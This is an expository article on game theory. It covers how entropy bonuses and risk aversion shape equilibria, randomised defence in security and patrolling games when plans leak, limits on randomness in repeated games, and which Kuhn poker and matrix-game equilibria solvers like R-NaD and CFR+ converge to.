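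A Nash strategy can jump when the payoffs change slightly because it maximises the guaranteed payoff, which is the smallest of several linear functions of the strategy. The maximum is normally at a corner, and a small change in the payoffs can make a distant corner the highest. Adding an entropy bonus makes the function curved, with a single peak that moves gradually as the payoffs change.

The softmax conditions give a limit on this movement. Suppose two payoff tables differ by at most ε in every entry, and their regularised equilibria are (x, y) and (x′, y′). Taking the softmax conditions for one game away from those for the other, and adding the two players' results, gives

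τ[ KL(x ‖ x′) + KL(x′ ‖ x) + KL(y ‖ y′) + KL(y′ ‖ y) ] ≤ ε( ‖x − x′‖ + ‖y − y′‖ )

where ‖x − x′‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The terms in which each player responds to the other cancel, because the game is zero-sum. By Pinsker's inequality, the left side is at least τ(‖x − x′‖² + ‖y − y′‖²), and it follows that

‖x − x′‖ + ‖y − y′‖ ≤ 2ε/τ

Halving the temperature doubles this limit, and at zero temperature there is no limit.

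In a zero-sum game, though, a jump in strategy does little harm by itself. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that if every payoff is wrong by at most ε, the loss in a symmetric game is at most ε. In other games the limit is 2ε, because the value of the game can also be wrong by up to ε. The player who switches entirely to row 3 when its true payoff is 0.19 loses only 0.01. For a regularised strategy, the same argument gives a higher limit of 2ε + τ(ln m + ln n). The worst-case bounds therefore never favour the entropy bonus in a zero-sum game, and any argument for it has to depend on how often different errors occur.

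Jumps matter much more when players need to coordinate. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* gives an example in which two players each earn 1 if both choose option 1, α if both choose option 2, and nothing if they differ. The usual rules for selecting an equilibrium pick option 1 when α is just below 1 and option 2 when it is just above. Two players who estimate α as 0.99 and 1.01 would therefore choose different options and earn nothing.

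An entropy bonus doesn't always solve the problem of selecting an equilibrium. With α = 1, the coordination game has a single regularised equilibrium only if the temperature τ is at least 0.5. At τ = 0.25 it has three, in which the probability of option 1 is about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. A zero-sum game has a unique regularised equilibrium at every positive temperature.

### Adding an aversion to risk

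Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, combine the entropy bonus with risk aversion. Each player imagines an adversary who can distort the opponents' strategies but pays a penalty for moving them far from what the opponents really do. If the penalty is KL divergence divided by a risk-aversion weight λ, the player values its strategy x at

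−(1/λ) ln E[ exp(−λ u(x, b)) ]

where b is the opponents' random choice of action. As λ falls to zero this becomes the ordinary expected payoff, and as λ grows it becomes the worst case over the opponents' actions.

The stag hunt, a classic coordination game, shows the effect. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. If the other hunter is 60% likely to choose the stag, the stag is worth 2.4 on average, so a risk-neutral hunter chooses it. With λ = 1, the formula gives the stag a value of only 0.89 and the hare a value of 2.

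Mazumdar and colleagues call the resulting solution a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. Combining risk aversion with an entropy bonus makes equilibria easy to compute in any matrix game and any game with a fixed number of stages, provided the two weights satisfy a condition that does not depend on the payoffs. Neither alone does this in every game. Mazumdar and colleagues also fitted the model to 13 two-player games from laboratory experiments, and found weights satisfying this condition that reproduce people's average strategies to within 1%.

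*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* turns this into a learning algorithm for long games in which the players estimate payoffs from experience. After K games its total regret is at most of order

L·B·√(K d³ H³) + K·H·(approximation errors)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here regret means the most that any player could gain by changing strategy, added up over all the games. H is the number of steps in a game, d is the number of features that describe each situation, and B is the largest value that a player can expect, including bonuses. L measures how strongly errors about the future carry back to earlier steps. The average contribution of the square-root term shrinks as K grows, but that of the approximation errors does not. A larger entropy bonus raises B and so weakens the bound. The regret also counts the bonuses and the risk penalties,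 so a low figure doesn't mean that a player is hard to exploit in the original payoffs.

The experiments compared this algorithm with a version that has only the entropy bonus and one that computes a Nash equilibrium at every step. The first test was a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid. The least risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stags and earned about 60 per game, while the most risk-averse hunted hares and earned about 20. When one partner sometimes took a fixed, unhelpful action, the hare hunters kept most of their earnings and the stag hunters lost a large share of theirs. These shares are relative to what each pair earned with a reliable partner, so a stag-hunting pair that keeps more than a third of 60 still earns more than a hare-hunting pair that keeps all of 20.

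The other test used Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a small kitchen and must deliver soup together. Alongside their training partner, players with an entropy bonus, whether or not they were also risk-averse, earned more than the Nash players, probably because the Nash players did not choose consistently among several equilibria. When the partner took an unhelpful action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse players kept 60–80% of their earnings, while the Nash players and those with only an entropy bonus kept less than 40%. With partners trained under a different algorithm, players with only the bonus again did about as well as the Nash players. In these tests, the entropy bonus made learning more consistent, and risk aversion made players robust to unfamiliar behaviour. Both games are cooperative, so the tests provide little evidence about play against opponents who look for weaknesses.

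### When the map is wrong

Savas and colleagues tested an entropy bonus in a zero-sum game in which the players were wrong about the environment. One player, the runner, tries to cross a five-by-five grid to a goal, and the other tries to catch it first. On the map both players have, the runner's Nash strategy is to walk straight to the goal, which always succeeds. But the real grid has an extra wall that neither player knows about.

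If the extra wall blocks the direct route, the Nash runner keeps walking into it and never reaches the goal. A runner with an entropy bonus at a temperature of 1/6 wins about 20% of the time. The same strategy wins about 85% of the time, instead of always, if there is no extra wall, and about 80% if the extra wall is in a different place. Raising the temperature helps only up to a point, and above about 1/4 the runner does worse.

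By these figures, the random runner wins more often overall only if the chance of a wall across the direct route is above about 43%. Much of the improvement from 0% to 20% also arises because the Nash runner cannot change its plan. A runner that noticed it was not moving and recalculated its route could get around the wall without random moves.

The pursuer in this test also keeps to the Nash strategy for the original map and does not learn how the runner now behaves. The results therefore measure protection against unexpected changes to the map. A pursuer that knew the real map and the runner's probabilities could win more often than this one did.

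## Does randomness help when the opponent can see part of the plan?

The minimax guarantee holds only while the random draw stays secret, and randomness cannot protect a player whose opponent sees the whole draw. Most real opponents see only part of the plan. Extra randomness can help against them, because they can then infer less about the rest from the part they see.

### Many plans with the same coverage

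Researchers have studied this problem mostly in security games. In these games, a defender has too few guards to protect every target and draws a plan at random, and an attacker then strikes one target. If the attack takes no time, the defender's expected payoff depends only on each target's coverage, the probability that a guard is there. Many mixtures of plans have the same coverage, and they are equally good against an attacker who sees no part of the plan.

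*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four targets and two guards. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if it is guarded and loses 2 if it is not. For targets 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 if the target is guarded and loses 1 if it is not. The defender does best by guarding targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, so an attack on any target gives the defender an expected payoff of 0.

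Now suppose the attacker can check target 1 before striking. The simplest mixture with the right coverage guards targets 1 and 2 together with probability 2/3, and targets 3 and 4 otherwise. If target 1 is guarded, the attacker knows that target 3 is not, so the attacker strikes target 3 and the defender loses 1. If target 1 is unguarded, the attacker strikes it and the defender loses 2. The defender loses 4/3 on average.

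The maximum-entropy mixture with the same coverage uses all six pairs of targets. It guards targets 1 and 2 together with probability 0.385, targets 3 and 4 together with probability 0.052, and each of the other four pairs with probability 0.141. An attacker who sees a guard at target 1 now faces a 21% chance of meeting the other guard at target 3, and the average loss falls to 0.91.

Of that loss, 0.67 comes from attacks on target 1 when the attacker sees that it is unguarded, and no rearrangement of the plans with the same coverage can change this. Randomness reduces only the loss from what the attacker infers about the other targets, from 0.67 to 0.24. Another mixture in the 2015 paper reduces it to 0.22, the lowest possible with this coverage. Maximising entropy is therefore a good rule of thumb here, but not exactly optimal.

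A defender who knows that target 1 will leak can do much better by changing the coverage. Under the optimal plan, one guard always stays at target 1, so checking it reveals nothing, and the other goes to target 2 with probability 5/9 and to targets 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each. The table gives the defender's average payoff from each plan, depending on which targets the attacker can check.

| Plan | No leak | Target 1 leaks | Target 2 leaks | Target 3 or 4 leaks |
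|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs only | 0 | −1.33 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Maximum entropy, same coverage | 0 | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| Optimal for a leak at target 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.44 | −1.22 |

The tailored plan does best of the three if target 1 leaks, but worst if nothing leaks. If target 2 leaks, it does worse than the mixture of only two plans.

### Why some correlation always remains

Xu and colleagues, in their work on rangers and poachers, call what the attacker exploits here the "curse of correlation". In their example with three patrol plans, a poacher who sees a ranger in the watched cell in the morning can infer that the rangers are following the third plan, which leaves two particular cells empty in the afternoon. If the poacher sees no ranger there, the rangers are following one of the other two plans, both of which leave the bottom-left cell empty in the afternoon. The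 poacher doesn't need to know the probabilities of the plans, only which cells are patrolled in the same plan.

More random plans weaken this correlation but cannot remove it. Let xᵢ be the coverage of target i, and let Xᵢ be 1 if the target is guarded and 0 if not. The entropy H(Xᵢ) measures the attacker's uncertainty about target i. Xu and colleagues prove that if the attacker watches a target k that is sometimes guarded and sometimes not, then on average

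Σ H(Xᵢ | Xₖ) < Σ H(Xᵢ)

where both sums run over the other targets. The proof takes two steps.

1. The attacker's new estimate of xᵢ depends on what happens at target k, but the average of the possible estimates is still xᵢ. Entropy is strictly concave, so the average uncertainty about target i falls unless the estimate never changes.
2. If the guards always cover K targets in total, they cover K − 1 of the others when target k is guarded and K when it is not. At least one estimate must therefore change.

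In the four-target example, the attacker starts with a total uncertainty of 1.91 nats about targets 2, 3 and 4. Checking target 1 reduces this to zero under the two-pair mixture, but only to 1.74 under the maximum-entropy mixture.

The second step depends on the defender using every guard. If two guards each flip a coin to decide whether to protect their own target, the coverage of the two targets is uncorrelated, but each guard is idle half the time on average.

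### Computing the most random plan

The maximum-entropy mixture gives each target a weight, and the probability of a plan is proportional to the product of the weights of the targets it covers. In the example, targets 1 and 2 have a weight of 2.73 and targets 3 and 4 have a weight of 1. The product is 7.46 for the pair 1 and 2, 2.73 for each mixed pair, and 1 for the pair 3 and 4.

To turn these scores into probabilities, the defender needs their total over all plans, and with real patrol routes the number of plans grows exponentially. Xu and colleagues show that drawing a plan from the maximum-entropy mixture is as hard as computing such weighted totals. They prove that it is #P-hard even with only two time periods, which puts it among problems like counting all the solutions to a puzzle, where even finding one can be hard.

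Some common cases are easy. If the guards can go anywhere, the method in the 2015 paper builds up the total one target at a time. For a small, fixed number of patrollers, a similar method moves through the day one period at a time, keeping a running total for each combination of cells the patrollers could occupy. For scheduling US air marshals on round-trip flights, sorting the flights by time makes each set of covered flights correspond to exactly one way of pairing them without crossings, so a program can count each set exactly once.

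For other cases, Xu and colleagues propose a heuristic called CARD. It repeatedly picks a plan that is best for a random objective, then works out how the remaining plans must make up the coverage. Each run mixes at most one more plan than there are targets, but the plans differ from run to run, so an attacker faces a very large set of possible plans.

The plan tailored to a known leak is hard to compute even when guards can go anywhere and only one target leaks. Xu, Jiang and colleagues prove that the central step of the usual method is NP-hard in this case. In their tests with 20 targets and 10 guards, the exact method took about three minutes per game, while the sampling methods finished within seconds.

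### How the most random plan did in tests

Xu and colleagues compared the tailored optimum, the maximum-entropy plan and CARD on randomly generated zero-sum games with 20 targets, six patrollers and payoffs between −10 and 10. They averaged the results over 20 games in each of three situations.

- When the defender knew exactly which target leaked, the tailored optimum was the best, as it must be, and the two more random methods were close behind.
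- When one target leaked but the defender had the wrong probabilities for which one, the tailored optimum did worse than both.
- When nothing leaked but the attacker had tricked the defender into expecting a leak, the tailored optimum again did worse than both.

The pattern was similar when the attacker could choose which target to watch, because the tailored plan weakens the other targets by moving guards towards the one that the defender expects to leak (see the four-target table).

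The second set of tests used patrols over time and compared the random methods with column generation, a standard method that finds the best coverage and then uses as few plans as it can. The attacker watched two randomly chosen cells in the first period and struck in the last. The maximum-entropy plan did significantly better than column generation in every test, and CARD usually did slightly worse than the maximum-entropy plan. With nine cells, the attacker's gain under both random methods approached the no-leak level as the number of periods grew. With nine periods, the gain stayed close to that level even when the attacker could watch six of the nine cells at the start.

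These tests favour randomness because a patroller's first position matters less as time passes. An attacker who could watch the cells just before striking would learn more.

For air marshals, column generation did worse when the marshals could cover a larger share of the flights, because it then needed even fewer plans. In games with 100 flights, it used 53 plans on average. CARD used 2,199, and the maximum-entropy method produced 99,997 different plans in 100,000 draws. When they wrote the paper, Xu and colleagues were testing their method for the US Federal Air Marshal Service's scheduling software.

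Choosing the most random of several plans with the same coverage is a special case of choosing the most random of several equilibria. The defender loses nothing by doing this if the attacker sees none of the plan, so the main objection is that a defender who knows what the attacker can see could do better.

### A patroller whom the attacker can watch

The attacks considered so far take no time. If an attack takes a while, the patroller may arrive and stop it, so the attacker's best move depends on where the patroller is. *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2025) assumes that the attacker knows the patroller's strategy, sees every move and can wait indefinitely for the best moment. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), on computer networks, compares attackers who see the defender's latest action,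 attackers who have only a probabilistic belief about it, and attackers who see nothing.

In *Patrol Security Game* (Yang, Weng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker chooses where and when to strike and how long to stay. The attacker earns a reward for each unit of time it stays and incurs a penalty if the patroller arrives. Whether randomness helps depends on the penalty and on what the attacker can see.

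A small example shows both effects. A patroller guards ten sites, each one step from all the others, and an attacker earns 1 per step. The patroller either walks a fixed circuit of the sites or moves at each step to a site chosen uniformly at random, possibly the current one. The table gives the most that an attacker who knows the strategy can expect to gain.

| Penalty if caught | Circuit, attacker sees the patroller | Circuit, attacker sees nothing | Random moves, either attacker |
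|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.6 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who can see the patroller following the circuit strikes as soon as the patroller leaves a site and stops one step before the patroller returns. This earns the attacker 9 at no risk, however large the penalty. At each step, the random patroller has a one-in-ten chance of arriving at the site, so the attacker can never strike safely.

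An attacker who sees nothing cannot time the attack, so the circuit is the better choice. A patroller on the circuit always reaches every site within ten steps, while the random patroller sometimes stays away for much longer. Yang and colleagues show that the circuit is optimal when the attacker sees nothing, there is no penalty and all sites are one step apart.

Their methods aim for a compromise between efficiency and entropy. One follows a short tour but skips each site with a fixed probability, which sets the balance between the two. On simulated data and real crime data, their methods held the attacker to a lower payoff than patrols designed only to reach sites quickly or only to maximise entropy.

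### An opponent who can ask any question

In the security games, the attacker learned whether one place was guarded. *Adversarial Leakage in Games*, by Alon, Emek and colleagues, studies a more powerful opponent, who can ask any b yes-or-no questions about the action the player has drawn. The player's payoff is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the game value q is the probability of success without a leak. In the paper's stronger model, the opponent chooses the questions after seeing the player's probabilities.

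With b answers the opponent can distinguish 2ᵇ cases and prepare a different column for each. The player then succeeds only with a row that beats all 2ᵇ columns. Some column holds the player's chance of success to at most q. Among the rows that beat this column, another column again beats at least a share 1 − q, and so on. After 2ᵇ columns, the player's chance of success is at most

q^(2ᵇ)

however random the strategy is. If q is 1/2, one answer reduces it to at most 1/4, two answers to 1/16 and three to 1/256.

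With enough answers, the opponent can win every time. Suppose the player has 1,000 rows, q is 1/2 and the opponent gets four answers. The bound is then 1/65,536. If some row beat all 16 columns, a player who chose uniformly would win with probability at least 1/1,000, which exceeds the bound. So no row beats them all, and the opponent wins against every strategy, although identifying the player's row exactly would take ten answers.

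A player whose chance of success is already high is much better protected. If the value is 1 − ε, any equilibrium strategy still succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2ᵇε. With a value of 0.99, three answers reduce the guarantee only to 0.92, and the player needs no extra randomness to secure it.

When only part of the plan leaks, a more random strategy can be better even if it has a lower value without a leak. Alon and colleagues construct a game with nine rows and 14 columns. The row player's only equilibrium strategy chooses between rows 1 and 2 with equal probability and succeeds half of the time. Each of these rows beats a different half of the columns, so the opponent can learn from a single answer which half is safe, and the player always fails. If the player instead chooses uniformly among the other seven rows, the chance of success is 3/7 without a leak and 1/7 after one answer,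 because for any two columns, at least one of the seven rows beats both.

The more random strategy gives up 0.07 when nothing leaks and gains 0.14 when one answer leaks, so it is better if the chance of a leak is above one third. Choosing the most random equilibrium would not help here, because the game has only one equilibrium.

The order of moves also matters. In Alon and colleagues' weaker model, the opponent must choose the questions first, and the player can see them before choosing a strategy. In some large games, a certain number of answers then has almost no effect on the player's chance of success, but slightly more would reduce it to zero.

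### When the information is the prize

Sometimes the opponent wants the information itself. In *Information Leakage Games*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2017) analyse an example in which Don has a secret number, 0 or 1, and a server compares it with a number that Alice supplies. Don chooses whether the server answers "is Don's number at most Alice's?" or "is it at least Alice's?". Alice sees the answer but not which question the server used.

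Suppose Alice supplies 0. The answer to the first question then reveals Don's number, and the answer to the second is always yes. If Don's number is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and he picks a question with a fair coin, Alice learns an average of 0.31 bits about his number without seeing the coin, compared with 0.5 bits if she saw it.

In an ordinary game, the payoff of a mixture is the average of the payoffs of its parts. In this game, a mixture leaks at most the average of what its parts would leak separately, and it can leak less. Randomising therefore has a benefit for Don beyond making the choice unpredictable. Alvim and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium still exists in such games and give algorithms for finding it.

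### Randomness in limited supply

An opponent may also gain because the player has too little randomness. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, consider matching pennies over many rounds, where the winner of each round receives 1 from the loser. Playing the equilibrium takes one fair coin flip per round, or one bit of entropy (0.693 nats). Suppose the player has only h bits per round on average, with h between 0 and 1.

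In any round, let p be the probability of the player's more likely side, given everything that the opponent has seen. The opponent bets on that side and expects to win 2p − 1. If H₂(p) is the entropy of the player's choice in bits, then

2p − 1 ≥ 1 − H₂(p)

The two sides are equal at p = 1/2 and at p = 1. Between these points, the left side is a straight line and the right side is a convex curve, so the curve lies below the line. The opponent therefore wins an average of at least 1 − h per round, so the player can guarantee at most h − 1.

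The player can reach this limit by flipping a fair coin in a share h of the rounds and playing predictably in the rest. The opponent wins 0 on average in the coin-flip rounds and 1 in every predictable round. Spreading the randomness evenly by using the same biased coin in every round leaves the player worse off.

| Bits per round | Biased coin in every round | Fair coin in some rounds |
|---|---|---|
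| 0.1 | −0.97 | −0.90 |
| 0.5 | −0.78 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.37 | −0.10 |

*Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2017) gives the limit for matching pennies as h/2, where a win pays the player 1 and a loss pays 0. With payoffs of 1 and −1, this limit becomes h − 1, so the results agree.

They also extend an earlier theorem about other zero-sum games. Let J(h) be the most that a player can guarantee in a single round with at most h bits of entropy. Over many rounds, the player can guarantee the value at h of the smallest concave function that is nowhere below J. The function is concave because the player can save randomness for some rounds, as in matching pennies. More available entropy never lowers this guarantee, but it stops helping once the player has enough for an equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium strategy in the two-by-two game needs 0.971 bits, and a player who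 uses the full bit plays uniformly and guarantees less.

Valizadeh and Gohari then let the opponent learn some of the randomness. In each round the player observes a random signal X, such as a coin flip, and the opponent observes a related signal Y. The same formula holds with h replaced by H(X|Y), the opponent's remaining uncertainty about X after seeing Y. If the player has one fair flip per round and the opponent sees each flip with probability 20%, the player has 0.8 secret bits per round and can guarantee −0.2 in matching pennies with stakes of 1.

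The player doesn't need to know which flips the opponent saw. For example, someone who has missed just one of ten flips still has no idea whether the number of heads is odd or even. This method wastes most of the flips. Valizadeh and Gohari instead use random hashing, which mixes long blocks of flips in a similar way but keeps almost all of the secret randomness. In a follow-up paper, Valizadeh and Gohari (2019) show that the resulting moves approach truly independent ones exponentially fast as the blocks get longer.

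These limits apply to opponents with unlimited computing power. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, a player can stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from a random one, so the player needs few truly random bits against a realistic opponent. Nobody has proved that they exist. Hubáček and colleagues show that if they do not, an efficient opponent can exploit the player in any repeated zero-sum game whose equilibrium requires randomness, whenever the player's supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

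## Among several equilibria, is the most random one the safest?

The most random of several equilibria has the same worst-case payoff as the others, and choosing it helps when part of the plan leaks. If nothing leaks, the choice matters only against opponents who make mistakes, and the best equilibrium depends on which mistakes they make.

### Equilibria that differ only against blunders

In a zero-sum game with value v, the row player's Nash strategies are the strategies that earn at least v on average against every column. They form a convex set, and each has zero exploitability.

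Against an optimal opponent, a Nash strategy earns exactly v. This is an average over the columns the opponent uses, and none of those columns gives the row player less than v, so each gives exactly v. Two Nash strategies can therefore earn different amounts only against columns that no optimal opponent chooses.

Matching pennies with an extra row and column shows how this works.

| | Heads | Tails | Blunder |
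|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Safe** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game's value is 0, and the column player should never choose the blunder. The row player's Nash strategies have probabilities (x, x, 1 − 2x), for any x between 0 and 1/2. Each earns 0 against heads and tails and 4x against the blunder. The most random of them has x = 1/3.

Now suppose instead that the safe row earns 2 against the blunder and the other two rows earn 0. The Nash strategies are the same, but they earn 2(1 − 2x) against the blunder.

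| x | Blunder pays heads and tails | Blunder pays the safe row | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For a player who doesn't know which kind of blunder to expect, x = 1/4 gives the largest gain in the worse case. The most random equilibrium yields a third less in its worse case. If both kinds of blunder are equally likely, every equilibrium yields an average gain of 1.

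### Why a vanishing bonus picks the most random equilibrium

An entropy bonus still settles the choice, even when the bonus is too small to change the payoffs noticeably. Suppose each player pays a penalty of τ times the KL divergence from a reference policy, r for the row player and r′ for the column player. Let (x, y) be the equilibrium of this regularised game, and let (x*, y*) be any Nash equilibrium of the original one. In the regularised game, neither player gains by switching to the Nash strategy:

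u(x, y) − τ KL(x ‖ r) ≥ u(x*, y) − τ KL(x* ‖ r) ≥ v − τ KL(x* ‖ r)

u(x, y) + τ KL(y ‖ r′) ≤ u(x, y*) + τ KL(y* ‖ r′) ≤ v + τ KL(y* ‖ r′)

The last step in each line holds because x* earns at least v against anything and y* concedes at most v. Combining the two lines removes u(x, y), v and τ:

KL(x ‖ r) + KL(y ‖ r′) ≤ KL(x* ‖ r) + KL(y* ‖ r′)

At every temperature, the regularised equilibrium is at least as close to the reference strategies as any Nash equilibrium. As the temperature falls to zero, it therefore approaches the Nash equilibrium closest to the references, which is unique because KL divergence is strictly convex. Any combination of the players' Nash strategies is also an equilibrium, so each player's strategy converges to the Nash strategy nearest its own reference. With uniform references, this limit is the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium.

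In the matching-pennies game, shrinking the bonus to zero therefore leads to x = 1/3 in both versions, although the blunders reward opposite changes. The limit depends on the set of equilibria and the reference, not on the payoffs from blunders.

### Which equilibrium solvers find

Leal tested which equilibrium several common algorithms reach in six small games whose equilibria can be worked out exactly. Five are matrix games, and the sixth is Kuhn poker, in which two players each put in one chip, receive one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and may bet one more chip. The first player's equilibrium strategies form a line. The player bluffs with the jack with some probability b between 0 and 1/3, bets the king with probability 3b, and calls a bet with the queen with probability 1/3 + b. These strategies all lose 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

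The main comparison is between R-NaD and CFR+. R-NaD solves a series of regularised games and resets its reference after each. CFR+ keeps running totals of how much better each action would have done, favours actions with high totals, and outputs the average of its strategies over time. In the three games with lopsided sets of equilibria, the two algorithms reached different equilibria.

| Game | Quantity measured | Most random equilibrium | R-NaD | CFR+ |
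|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game with a line of equilibria | Probability of row 1 | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.275 |
| Matrix game with a two-dimensional set | Probability of row 1 | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.246 |
| Kuhn poker | Probability of bluffing with the jack | 0.201 | 0.180 | 0.068 |

In the other three games, which are more symmetric, both algorithms found the most random equilibrium.

Leal then generated 180 random matrix games. Each added one to three safe rows, worth exactly the game value, to a two-by-two game with a single mixed equilibrium. Both algorithms converged in 162 of the games. R-NaD reached the most random equilibrium in all 162, while CFR+ reached a less random one in 94%, with an average entropy difference of 0.12 nats.

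Running CFR+ for longer did not bring it closer to the most random equilibrium. In the first game in the table, its probability of row 1 moved further away, from 0.272 after 2,000 iterations to 0.283 after 200,000. A common explanation is that methods in this family set negative totals to zero, which favours sparse strategies. But when Leal replaced this step with a softmax in CFR, the older version of the algorithm, the strategies became even less random. The cause is still unknown.

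Any of these equilibria is a correct solution of the game. The results show that the choice of solver determines which one is found, and that a program trained with a resetting entropy bonus will usually end up at or near the most random one.

### What is proved and what is conjecture

The argument above applies when the reference is fixed and the temperature falls to zero. R-NaD instead keeps the temperature fixed and moves the reference. Leal conjectures that R-NaD reaches the Nash equilibrium nearest to its first reference in every two-player zero-sum game, and says that the data support this well but that it is unproven.

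A proof is possible for some matrix games. If each round is solved exactly, the log probability of an action after several rounds equals its log probability in the first reference, plus 1/τ times its total payoff over all the rounds, plus a constant. If every column is played in at least one optimal opponent strategy, the row player's Nash strategies all earn the same payoff as each other in every round, so their total payoffs are also equal. The process can then converge only to the equilibrium nearest to the first reference. All 180 random games meet this condition, which explains the perfect match.

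The conjecture fails in the matching-pennies game with a blunder that rewards heads and tails. The column player sometimes chooses the blunder in the early rounds, which raises the totals for heads and tails, and later rounds never remove this advantage. With uniform starting references and each round solved exactly at τ = 1, x is 0.356 after the first round and 0.362 after the second, and settles at 0.364 instead of 1/3. At τ = 0.5 it settles at 0.347. The result approaches the most random equilibrium only as the temperature falls.

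Something similar may explain why R-NaD misses the most random equilibrium in Kuhn poker, where it bluffs with probability 0.180 instead of 0.201. Kuhn poker contains blunders that no optimal opponent makes, such as folding a king. *The Curvature Shadow*, which studies this discrepancy, suggests instead that it arises because the algorithm weights decisions by how often play reaches them. The paper argues that the discrepancy is an artefact that disappears as the temperature falls.

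Part of its evidence is that R-NaD's results fit a formula almost perfectly. Near its peak, the entropy curve is roughly a parabola, so a strategy whose entropy is δ below the maximum is about √(2δ/κ) away from the peak, where κ is the curvature. Any equilibrium close to the peak would fit this formula, so the fit doesn't show that the discrepancy disappears. Better evidence is that lowering the temperature from 0.80 to 0.18 reduced the discrepancy from 0.022 to 0.012. Learning became unstable below 0.15, so the claim that the discrepancy disappears completely is an extrapolation.

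"Most random" is also ambiguous in a game with several decisions. The most random equilibrium in Kuhn poker bluffs with probability 0.201 if every decision counts equally, and 0.216 if decisions are weighted by how often play reaches them.

### Choosing an equilibrium on purpose

If the reference determines the equilibrium, a player can choose the equilibrium by choosing the reference. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) tested this on Kuhn poker and four matrix games, with 20 training runs per setting. Leal set the first reference to the desired equilibrium, then ran R-NaD with its usual resets. The results were within 0.007 of the requested probability on average, with a median gap of about 0.00005.

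The starting strategy had no such influence. In one Kuhn poker test, the program started with a bluffing probability of 0.05 and a reference of 0.30, and it ended at 0.300. With the two values swapped, it ended at 0.050.

The method failed near the edge of one matrix game's set of equilibria, where the target was 0.32 but the result was 0.186. Solving a round exactly would leave the reference strategy unchanged if it was already an equilibrium, so the error must come from the learning process. Large learning steps caused similar trouble. In one game, they produced strategies that were almost unexploitable but scattered widely along the line of equilibria, so a single run could wrongly suggest that the algorithm tends towards a particular equilibrium.

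A fixed reference that is not an equilibrium leaves a much larger gap. In Kuhn poker, Leal used a mixture of an equilibrium and the uniform strategy as a fixed reference. The gap was 0.25 at a temperature of 2 and 0.085 at a temperature of 0.35, but it rose again at a temperature of 0.25, where learning became unstable. Even the smallest gap is larger than the game value of 0.056. Resetting the reference avoids this problem.

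Leal also tested whether the choice of equilibrium affects worst-case safety. Nine equilibria of Kuhn poker all lost about 0.0556 per hand against a best-responding opponent, differing by at most 0.00014, so the most random equilibrium has no worst-case advantage over the others.

### Tests against flawed opponents

Leal did find an advantage for R-NaD against imperfect opponents. Leal froze the first player's strategies from R-NaD and CFR+ and matched them against opponents who fold or call too often. In Kuhn poker, the R-NaD strategy earned more than the CFR+ strategy against all 25 flawed opponents, by at most 0.018 chips per hand.

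In Kuhn poker, we can check exactly where this advantage comes from. If the second player bluffs or calls with the wrong frequency, but only with cards for which an optimal player mixes, every equilibrium strategy for the first player still loses exactly 1/18 on average. The strategies differ only against blunders, and different blunders favour different strategies. Suppose the second player makes a blunder with probability e whenever it has the chance.

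- Folding a king to a bet gives the first player an extra be/2 per hand. Calling a bet with a jack gives the same amount.
- Betting a queen after the first player checks gives an extra (1 − 3b)e/6.

Frequent bluffers gain more from the folding and calling errors, and cautious players gain more from the betting error. The table gives the extra chips per hand when e = 0.3.

| Probability of bluffing with the jack | Opponent folds kings or calls with jacks | Opponent bets queens |
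|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.068 (CFR+) | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 0.167 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.201 (most random) | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 0.333 | 0.050 | 0 |

Leal's opponents folded or called too much, so the strategy that bluffs more earned more against them. The most aggressive equilibrium would have done even better. This agrees with the steering experiments, in which earnings against an opponent who folds too often rose steadily with the bluffing probability. If the opponent bets queens too often, the CFR+ strategy earns more than the most random one. The best hedge between these two errors is a bluffing probability of 1/6, somewhat below that of the most random equilibrium.

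In the matrix games, Leal reports smaller differences, between 0.003 and 0.008, and CFR+ does better against 17 of the 25 opponents in two of the games. These differences should be zero for exact equilibria. The first game in the table of solvers has payoffs of (3, −1) in row 1, (−1, 1) in row 2 and 1/3 in both columns of the safe row. Its Nash strategies play the three rows with probabilities (c, 2c, 1 − 3c). They earn 3c − 2c + (1 − 3c)/3 = 1/3 against column 1 and −c + 2c + (1 − 3c)/3 = 1/3 against column 2, so they earn 1/3 against every opponent.

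The differences must therefore come from incomplete convergence. CFR+ still had a gap of about 0.01 in both games, which is large enough to account for them. In the first game, an inexact strategy always averages exactly 1/3 over the opponent's equilibrium probabilities, so it has to do better than 1/3 against some opponents and worse against others. This is why neither solver appeared to dominate. CFR+ also had a gap of about 0.01 in Kuhn poker, so solver error may account for some of the 0.018 there.

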